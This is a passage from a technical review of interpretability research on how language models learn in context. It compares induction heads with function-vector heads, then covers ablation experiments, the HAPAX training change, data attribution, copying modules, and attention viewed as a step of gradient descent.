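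Function-vector heads are still attention heads, so if they account for most few-shot learning, this counts against the claims about induction heads but not against the claim about data control. The two kinds of heads are easy to confuse because the function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would from the same position. But Todd and colleagues found that some of them don't attend this way on other repeated text. Crosbie and Shutova's knockout would affect both kinds, since it stops a head from attending to the labels regardless of how the head uses them.

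### Comparing the two kinds of heads

Yin and Steinhardt directly compared induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention over a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, and Todd and colleagues' function-vector score. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, so that they didn't select and test heads on the same tasks.

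In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. But the two scores are related. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the typical induction head ranks about as high on function-vector score.

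At first, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this relationship and removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. The gap between the two effects shrank as they removed more heads, perhaps because the two sets overlapped more.

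They then repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect.

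The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models, but those were attention-only models they had trained themselves.

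Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads. They suggest that earlier ablation studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads that also carry function vectors. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the tasks differ too. In Crosbie and Shutova's abstract tasks, the answer is always one of a few labels already in the prompt, and nothing the model learned in training connects repeated letters with "Foo". Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues, whose collection includes abstractive tasks such as antonyms and capitals.

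The comparison also favours function-vector heads because of how the heads are chosen. Function-vector heads are scored by how much their output improves few-shot answers, so removing the top heads is likely to make those answers worse. Induction heads are chosen by their attention on random tokens, which need not be related to the tasks. Testing on separate tasks prevents heads from qualifying because of one particular task, but it doesn't remove this difference. The finding that removing induction heads harms performance no more than removing random heads is therefore more informative than the finding that function-vector heads matter more.

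### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight points in the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Induction scores rose abruptly, then levelled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads that were function-vector heads at the end of training had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. The function-vector heads' induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that were induction heads at the end of training never had high function-vector scores.

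Few-shot accuracy started to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads emerged, and continued to improve throughout training. If function-vector heads later took over the role of induction heads, ablating heads in the trained models would not reveal that induction heads had contributed earlier.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the change. The first is that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which training replaces because the later mechanism works better. This doesn't account for function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is that the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still does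 a lot of damage. However, they spared only the top 2% of induction heads, so a head at the 92nd percentile of induction scores would count as a pure function-vector head even if it still did some induction.

### Models that rely more on induction heads

The balance between the two kinds of head can depend on how a model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models based on a 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first is an ordinary transformer. The second started with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of its own layers, which then continued to train separately. The third is looped, using one block of eight layers twice.

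With Yin and Steinhardt's exclusions, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more in all three models, while removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more. But when larger shares of heads were removed, losing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, copying layers seems to have spread the induction heads. Its 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying.

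The same experiments help explain why the two measures disagree. With 9% of heads removed, the extra loss from missing function-vector heads was already substantial early in a text and then stayed roughly level, while the extra loss from missing induction heads grew with position. Subtracting the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50 cancels most of a constant increase, so function-vector heads can matter throughout a text but hardly affect the token-loss difference. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads were still more important than induction heads for predicting later tokens, even though removing induction heads changed the difference more.

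### Copying lists and reading aloud

Removing induction heads has its clearest effect on tasks that require copying in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models several lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and asked them to copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed a letter with the next one in the list 98% of the time. Removing the 50 strongest induction heads reduced this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads reduced it to 90%.

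Results for other models were less regular. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 induction heads reduced the rate to 0.54, but removing 25 random heads reduced it to 0.46. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B still copied perfectly after losing 50 random heads, but failed completely after losing 50 induction heads. It also failed completely after losing 100 random heads, so removing that many heads cannot separate the role of induction heads from general damage to the model.

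Bajaj and colleagues also gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it the first time. This preference weakened when induction heads were removed, but often strengthened when random heads were removed. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probability was about 4.4% with one random head removed, 1.4% with 100 induction heads removed, and 6.9% with 100 random heads removed. Some of the other heads apparently suppress induction in the complete model.

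A similar result holds for speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that processes speech and text as one sequence of tokens. The prompt paired written sentences with recordings of them, and the model had to read a new sentence aloud. It picked up the task from one example. Setting the outputs of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to zero removed this ability, while doing the same to 50 random heads had only a small effect.

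Pouw and colleagues scored each head's prefix matching separately on speech and text tokens. Of the top 50 heads for each, 25 were on both lists. Removing the 25 heads that were only on the speech list did about as much damage as removing all 50. Removing the 25 text-only heads did less damage. Removing the 50 heads that attended most to tokens unrelated to prefix matching slightly improved performance.

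Copying content from the prompt helps in both tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that induction heads matter for tasks of this kind than for few-shot learning as a whole. Neither study excluded function-vector heads from removal. This matters less for copying letters in order, because even with a vector that specifies "copy the list", the model would still need some way to find the next letter.

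### Function vectors depend on the prompt's format

The name "function vector" suggests that the vector represents a relation, such as "opposite of", regardless of how the question is asked. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors work across 20 prompt templates, though less consistently than with the original template. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared formats that differ more from one another: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used seven relations and four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

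Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Function vectors for the same relation had a cosine similarity near 0 when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation.

The difference affects what the vectors do. Opiełka and colleagues gave this model a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". An antonym vector extracted from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French questions made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. So the vector encodes the form of the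 answer as well as the relation.

Other heads represent the relation more consistently. Opiełka and colleagues selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats, and summed those outputs into what they call concept vectors. Almost none of these heads were function-vector heads. All three antonym concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. But concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and had little effect without examples.

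This result doesn't undermine the importance of function-vector heads for few-shot accuracy. When Opiełka and colleagues transferred head outputs between formats, they still identified the same function-vector heads as the ones that affect answers. But the result weakens the idea that these heads work at a purely abstract level while induction heads deal with surface patterns, because function-vector heads also transmit some information about surface form.

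### What removing heads can and can't establish

If removing a group of heads has little effect, other heads may be doing the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports an experiment on six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and at least 768 dimensions in the residual stream. Deleting two directions from the residual stream, so that no head could use them to communicate, eliminated 82 to 96% of the models' ability to perform induction. This method doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. Backup heads might compensate for the loss of a few heads, but they can't compensate for this deletion if they communicate through the same directions.

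Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads, so a few backup heads are less likely to explain their result. But the function-vector heads they protected have fairly high induction scores. If those heads can also perform induction, the experiment shows only that few-shot learning can work without the other induction heads, and the model may still have used induction.

Removing heads can also have a small effect because their contributions offset each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on tasks where four examples demonstrate a numerical rule, such as labelling a pair of numbers "A" if their sum is above 7. Of the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some ("writers") pushed the model toward the correct answer and others ("cancellers") pushed it away. Wang measured each model's preference for the correct answer as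 the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

In one model, removing the writers reduced this preference by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both changed it by almost nothing, so that test alone would not have shown that either group mattered. Across all models and tasks, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models weren't very good at these tasks. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give about 50%.

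The choice of replacement for a head's output can also matter, because a zero removes any constant signal that later layers depend on, while an average keeps it. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with averages, zeros and the outputs of other randomly chosen heads, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this choice. Wang's results are less stable. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, and replacing the writers' outputs reduced accuracy on one type of rule but increased it on the other.

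"Mean ablation" can refer to different operations. It can mean replacing a head's output with an average over other prompts, but Bajaj and colleagues instead made each head attend equally to all available tokens. The head still sends information about the current prompt but no longer selects any part of it. This reduced the models' preference for the next word less than removing the heads did.

A large effect from removing a head doesn't show what the head does. Comparing induction heads with random heads controls for some of the general damage from removal, but random heads may also be much less important to the model in ways unrelated to induction.

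Heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads are the hardest to interpret, because removing such a head stops both functions. When researchers remove induction heads, they attribute either all of these heads' contribution to induction, by removing them too, or none of it, by keeping them. Crosbie and Shutova's knockout is more selective, but it blocks attention that both mechanisms use. Separating the two mechanisms within one head would require changing its output but not its attention, so that it still carried information about the task but no longer promoted the token it attends to. Since all these interventions take place after training, they can't show whether function-vector heads could have formed without induction heads.

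## Changing training to suppress or strengthen induction heads

One way to test whether few-shot learning can develop without induction heads is to reduce how much training rewards copying. Şahin and colleagues did this with HAPAX, named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. They changed which tokens count toward the training loss without changing the architecture or the text.

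### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

HAPAX ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same passage. If x_j is the token at position j, the masked positions are

```
M = { j : (x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some earlier i }
```

The loss is the average over the set U of all other positions, where |U| is their number:

```
loss = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(x_t | earlier tokens),   summed over t in U
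```

In "cat sat mat cat sat", HAPAX masks only the last "sat". The second "cat" still counts toward the loss because the pair "mat cat" is new. The model can still attend to masked tokens, but the loss excludes its predictions of them.

The rule removes the reward for induction and actively discourages it. At every position that still counts in training, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the passage. A model that predicted "sat" again after "cat" would therefore be wrong at every such position.

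Şahin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, with and without HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and had it predict the missing one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

A control model had the same number of positions per passage masked at random, because learning from fewer tokens might make a model worse at everything. After 5,000 steps, the normal model copied correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens HAPAX masks. The control's training stopped at that point, about a quarter of the way through the full run. The HAPAX model probably recovered some copying later, since a 66% drop from above 90% would leave it at around 30%.

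In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 0.8 at some point in training. The HAPAX model had one such head, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the normal model. This is expected from a loss that penalises repetition.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the heads directly. When they penalised the induction attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and could still copy. When they reset the weights of any head that began to do induction, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce some mechanism for copying as long as copying helps the model predict the text.

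Some prefix matching may survive HAPAX because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. In one test, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the random heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the HAPAX model's three strongest prefix-matching heads were among those that responded.

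### Few-shot accuracy with little copying

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Şahin and colleagues ran it in the standard way and again with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the query. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
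| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The normal model scores slightly higher in the standard test but much lower when the answer is excluded. On film reviews, for instance, its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of its standard score comes from repeating labels from the examples.

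However, excluding the answer also favours HAPAX, so neither version of the test is neutral on tasks with two labels. If the answer is "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative", which gives a model trained not to repeat itself an advantage unrelated to learning the task. HAPAX's accuracy on film reviews rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the answer was excluded, although the examples had become less informative.

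The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changes either model's score. HAPAX scored higher than the normal model on both groups. It formed plurals correctly 76.6% of the time, against 63.9% for the normal model, and past tenses 78.2% of the time, against 55.3%. Suppressing induction evidently did not prevent few-shot learning on these tasks. It may even have helped, perhaps because more of the training went into tokens that the model couldn't copy.

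On extractive tasks, by contrast, the HAPAX model did worse than the normal model on all but one of the tasks where the two differed significantly. For example, when asked to give the first of three words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, so they don't need a full set of strong induction heads to develop. Removing them also still did more damage than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. But a normal model may still use the induction circuit, since removing just its two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost less. The same skill can apparently develop in different ways. HAPAX shows that few-shot learning can work without most induction heads, but it's still unclear how much few-shot learning relies on them in ordinary training.

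Most of these results come from one random seed. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with other seeds, different hardware and a different number format, and found the same general pattern. In both pairs, abstractive accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose at about the same time in the normal and HAPAX models. A pair with 2.8 billion parameters also showed a similar pattern, with standard scores of 23.0% for normal training and 25.2% for HAPAX.

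The low scores are a bigger limitation. The 1-billion-parameter models got 0.7% and 2.2% right on antonyms, and 1.7% and 2.2% on Polish–English translation. Differences between scores this low are weak evidence about models that can do these tasks well. Larger models might also depend on induction for harder tasks that the 1-billion-parameter models can't do.

Şahin and colleagues also tested a stricter version of HAPAX that masks pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. These tokens are distinct but have similar vectors, so without the extra masking a model can still learn a loose form of copying from them. The change raised the masked share to 52.5% of positions. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, but abstractive accuracy also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded. The researchers attribute the fall in abstractive accuracy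 to the loss of useful training signal. That is plausible, but the remaining induction heads might also have been useful. A control with 52.5% of positions masked at random would help to separate these explanations.

### What happens to the token-loss difference

In the two additional normal runs, the token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600, during the usual phase change. In the corresponding HAPAX runs, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Later tokens are more likely to repeat earlier text, and these models had learned to predict new continuations.

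Measured by the token-loss difference, HAPAX destroyed in-context learning. But few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks was intact, so the difference can't be measuring that ability. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only passages where induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX's. The jump therefore seems to come mainly from tokens that a model can get right by copying.

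The comparison between the two models on these passages is slightly uneven, though, because HAPAX trains on this kind of token, while a normal model also has to assign some probability to the next word being a repeat. The lack of a jump in the normal model is more informative because it doesn't depend on how well HAPAX does.

### Moving induction heads through the data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers identified the training examples that contribute most to an induction head, then retrained the model with those examples removed or duplicated. In-context learning got worse when they suppressed the head and better when they strengthened it. They present this as direct causal evidence for the link Olsson and colleagues proposed.

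To find the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a small increase in the weight of one example would change the trained model. The influence of an example z on a head is

```
influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

Here f is how strongly the head promotes the token it should copy, measured on random repeated text, and L(z) is the loss on example z. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Training lowers the loss by moving against ∇L(z), so an example has a positive influence if that movement also strengthens the head. The calculation covers only the head's own weights, which keeps it feasible to compute but leaves out effects that pass through earlier heads.

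The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files full of identical tags, LaTeX code, and seemingly meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". In four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, induction heads formed later or were weaker when such examples, at most about 10% of the data, were removed from the period in which the heads form. Duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random examples had no comparable effect.

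The researchers measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the loss at token 500 minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens, which is close to the token-loss difference with the sign reversed. HAPAX gives the same result on that kind of measure, since it weakened induction heads and the gain from context disappeared. The two experiments disagree only if token loss is assumed to represent few-shot learning as well, and HAPAX is evidence against that assumption, at least for abstractive tasks.

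Removing repetitive text takes away practice at copying in general, so the loss on repeated tokens could rise even if other heads were responsible for the copying. The researchers acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible. Their interventions mainly changed when the induction heads developed, since the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the selected examples. The results therefore support a link between copying data, induction heads and token loss during that period, but they are weaker evidence about what a fully trained model needs.

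They also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs to generate more text of the same kind. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% at the end of the period. In the 160-million-parameter model, examples based on the 14-million-parameter model worked better than examples based on the larger model itself. General language loss and recall of facts hardly changed.

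### Adding practice at copying

If induction heads limited few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct. They inserted snippets into ordinary training text, each with 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed both kinds of snippet. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

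On 14 standard benchmarks with three examples each, the snippets made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, natural text alone scored 24.2% and the three kinds of snippets between 23.6% and 24.3%. Sabry and Belz also used 19 simpler tasks with ten examples, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
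| Natural only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With forward copies | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed copies | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

The clearest difference is at the largest size, where the model trained on natural text did best. It scored 69.4% on picking the first of three items, compared with 52.4% for the model trained with forward copies. Practice at copying might have been expected to help, since many of these tasks are extractive.

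Sabry and Belz conclude that a stronger induction signature doesn't guarantee better few-shot learning, but their own measurements weaken the case for this. At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets did produce induction heads in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and higher peaks in induction scores, as well as better few-shot accuracy. The comparison therefore can't show the effect of strengthening induction heads alone.

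The smallest models don't provide much evidence either, because shuffling the answers in their examples didn't reduce their scores, which suggests that they weren't learning the task from the examples. The snippets also took the place of natural text in the training data. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity on ordinary text was 14.9 with each kind of snippet and 14.1 without, so some of the loss in few-shot accuracy may be due to the model being worse at predicting text in general.

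Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction head in each layer (30 heads in the largest model). Few-shot accuracy on the simpler tasks fell by 19.5% of its value in the natural-text model and by 8.7 to 14.5% in the others. Removing the same number of random heads reduced it by 4% or less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets spread induction over redundant heads, so that the model depends less on any one of them. The natural-text model may also have lost more accuracy because its removed heads were stronger. Like most earlier ablations, this one didn't exclude induction heads that also act as function-vector heads.

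Even though the reversed snippets explicitly trained the model to copy backwards, almost no heads developed the attention pattern that backward copying requires.

### Giving copying its own module

Another approach has a different part of the network do the copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a small module after the last layer that points to an earlier position and proposes the token there. They note that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token window.

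The module compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, as an attention head does. It adds up the resulting weights for all positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for every token in the context. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

```
p(token) = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary(token) + λ · p_copy(token)
```

The network computes λ, the weight on the copying probability, separately at each position, and λ can be close to zero when there is nothing to copy. If λ is 0.6, and "sat" has an ordinary probability of 0.1 and a copying probability of 0.9, its combined probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58.

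In models with 1.7 billion parameters, Godey and Artzi counted the heads that gave an average of more than 0.3 of their attention to the token that induction would predict. On random sequences of 64 tokens repeated once, the models with the module had 4 such heads and those without it had 13 to 15, yet the models with the module copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, because other parts of the model can do the copying.

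To copy "sat" after "cat", the module must point to "sat" because "cat" came before it. This requires the same kind of match that an induction head makes, so the result doesn't show that in-context learning can do without induction. The module's weights also depend on the input, and the model as a whole is at least as data-controlled as before.

The module improved scores on a group of few-shot tasks with long prompts, from 20.7% to 28.3% in models with full attention and by more in two other designs. But these prompts were up to 16,000 tokens long, four times the length used in training, and the ordinary model with full attention predicts text very badly beyond its training length. The gain may therefore come from handling long texts better. Godey and Artzi didn't run an abstractive test like that of Şahin and colleagues.

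They also attribute most of the benefit to the module's effect on the training signal rather than to copying. An ordinary model sends this signal back through a narrow final layer, and the module adds a second path. When they stopped the signal from flowing back through the module, most of the improvement disappeared, although the module could still copy. This makes it hard to credit copying, or the smaller number of induction heads, for better results on other tasks.

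### How training builds an induction head

These experiments change how much training rewards copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model responds to that reward in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. The prompt lists items with their labels, then repeats one item, and the model must give its label. The items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorise the pairs. The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs.

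With vectors of length D, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. The proof relies on a symmetry of the data, which have no preferred direction. Rotating all the item and label vectors changes nothing on average, so an average training step can't favour any direction either. Each block of a weight matrix must then be zero or a number times the identity matrix. Blocks that compare positions can also include a second term, a number times a fixed matrix that links each item's position to its label's. If all weights start at zero, every training step preserves this form, and 19 numbers describe the whole network.

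When they trained the network, only three of these numbers became large, and together they form an induction head:

- α makes each label in the first layer attend to the item before it.
- β makes the repeated item in the second layer attend to the label that followed its earlier copy.
- γ sends that label to the output.

The loss fell as these three grew. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly faster, so its formation doesn't depend on any of them.

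They also prove that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. One reason to expect this order is that if γ is zero, nothing from the second layer reaches the output, so changing α or β has no effect on the loss. In turn, α can matter only once β makes the second layer use what the first has gathered. The total time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as much training.

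The proofs assume weights that start at exactly zero and training on the loss averaged over all possible data, but ordinary training from small random weights gave the predicted structure. A larger limitation is that the task can only be solved by looking up the label, so the analysis explains how an induction head forms when the data require one, but not how often natural text requires one.

Natural text requires this partly because it is bursty. A name that is rare in general may occur ten times on one page. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of images with labels. The models learned to use the context when classes came in bursts and when there were many rare classes. A model can store a class's label in its weights if the class appears often throughout training. With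 a skewed distribution like that of words, where a few are common and most are rare, a model could learn both to use the context and to store labels in its weights.

In-context learning of this kind can fade if training continues. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied small models that first used the labels in their context and later relied more on their weights. The two strategies compete but share parts of the same circuit, including induction heads, so a head can persist after the ability it first supported has faded.

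Language models show only part of this pattern. In the normal training runs of Şahin and colleagues, the prefix-matching scores of many heads peaked early and then declined. The token-loss difference fell only from a peak of 0.45 nats to 0.42 and stayed there for the rest of the 18,000 steps. The models thus kept using their context about as much even as their heads scored lower on random sequences, as one would expect if some induction heads turn into function-vector heads.

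## Attention as a step of gradient descent

Induction heads look up what followed an earlier token. In another account of in-context learning, attention fits a small model to the examples in the prompt and applies it to the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that attention fits this model by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent measures how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The small model exists only in the vectors passing through the network, so fitting it leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

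### One step, computed in two ways

Suppose the prompt contains inputs x_i with labels y_i, and the small model predicts w·x. The loss is half the sum of squared errors:

```
loss     = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²
gradient = Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i
```

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives new weights and a prediction for the query q:

```
w          = η Σ y_i x_i
prediction = η Σ y_i (x_i · q)
```

Linear attention omits the softmax, so its weights are the plain dot products of queries and keys and can be negative or larger than one. If each example's key is its input and its value is its label, the layer computes Σ y_i (x_i · q), which the output matrix can multiply by η. Gradient descent and linear attention therefore give the same prediction. They differ only in whether the inputs are multiplied first by the labels or by the query.

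With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the rule is to double the input, so the right answer for the query 3 is 6. For a step size of 0.1:

- Gradient descent finds w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0, and predicts 1.0 × 3 = 3.0.
- Linear attention gives the examples weights of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and predicts 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3.0.

At w = 1 the gradient is −5, so a second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A second attention layer can take this step even though the network doesn't store w. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer subtracts the predictions so far from the labels, and the next layer fits what is left. The query's label starts at 0, so it ends as the negative of the prediction.

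| | Label of input 1 | Label of input 2 | Label of query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

A step size of 0.2 would have given 6 in one step, while any step size above 0.4 would move the predictions further from 6 at every step. The best step size depends on the inputs, but a trained layer has to use the same one for every prompt.

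This is a concrete mechanism for data control. Linear attention multiplies the values by a matrix A, but the same calculation can be written as applying another matrix, η Σ y_i x_iᵀ, to the query. The layer computes this second matrix from the prompt as a model of the examples, though usually a rough one after one step of gradient descent.

### What trained models compute

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems, with a new problem in every prompt. Each problem had a random linear rule and ten examples, each with ten input numbers and the label the rule gave them. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best fixed step size, and made nearly the same predictions. Both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training.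 After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two left the loss unchanged.

Theory supports this result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, reports a proof that when the inputs are normally distributed, a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible training loss by performing one step of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof that the best layer performs one preconditioned step, in which a matrix first rescales the gradient.

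Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also changes the inputs between steps. If the inputs vary a lot in one direction, plain gradient descent needs a small step size, which makes it learn slowly in the others. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so one step size suits all directions better. To match a five-layer model, the researchers had to tune a step size and a shrinking factor for each layer.

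Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared transformers with several textbook algorithms. Their models had softmax attention and MLPs, and were trained on prompts with 40 examples. One of the algorithms was ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error. Another was ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights. With a single input number, the ridge solution is

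```
w = Σ x_i y_i / ( Σ x_i² + λ )
```

In the doubling example this is 10 / (5 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct. With λ = 5, the weight is 1 and the prediction is 3.0, the same as after one gradient step, so we can't identify the algorithm from a single prediction. Akyürek and colleagues averaged the differences between predictions over many random problems.

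The best match depended on the depth of the model:

- With one layer, one gradient step was the closest algorithm, though it still wasn't a good match.
- With two to four layers, ridge regression was the closest.
- With eight or more layers, the models matched ordinary least squares.

A 16-layer model agreed with least squares even when the prompt had fewer examples than the inputs had dimensions. Many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest norm. With noisy labels, the model matched ridge regression with the λ that is optimal for that amount of noise. This is expected of a model trained to minimise its average error, whichever method it uses.

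Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to read quantities from the transformer's internal vectors. They could read the sum Σ y_i x_i from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12. But a direct solution of the regression problem also starts with that sum, so this order isn't evidence for gradient descent in particular. The results are good evidence that these transformers fit a model to their prompts, but weaker evidence that they do it by gradient descent.

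### Pairing inputs with labels

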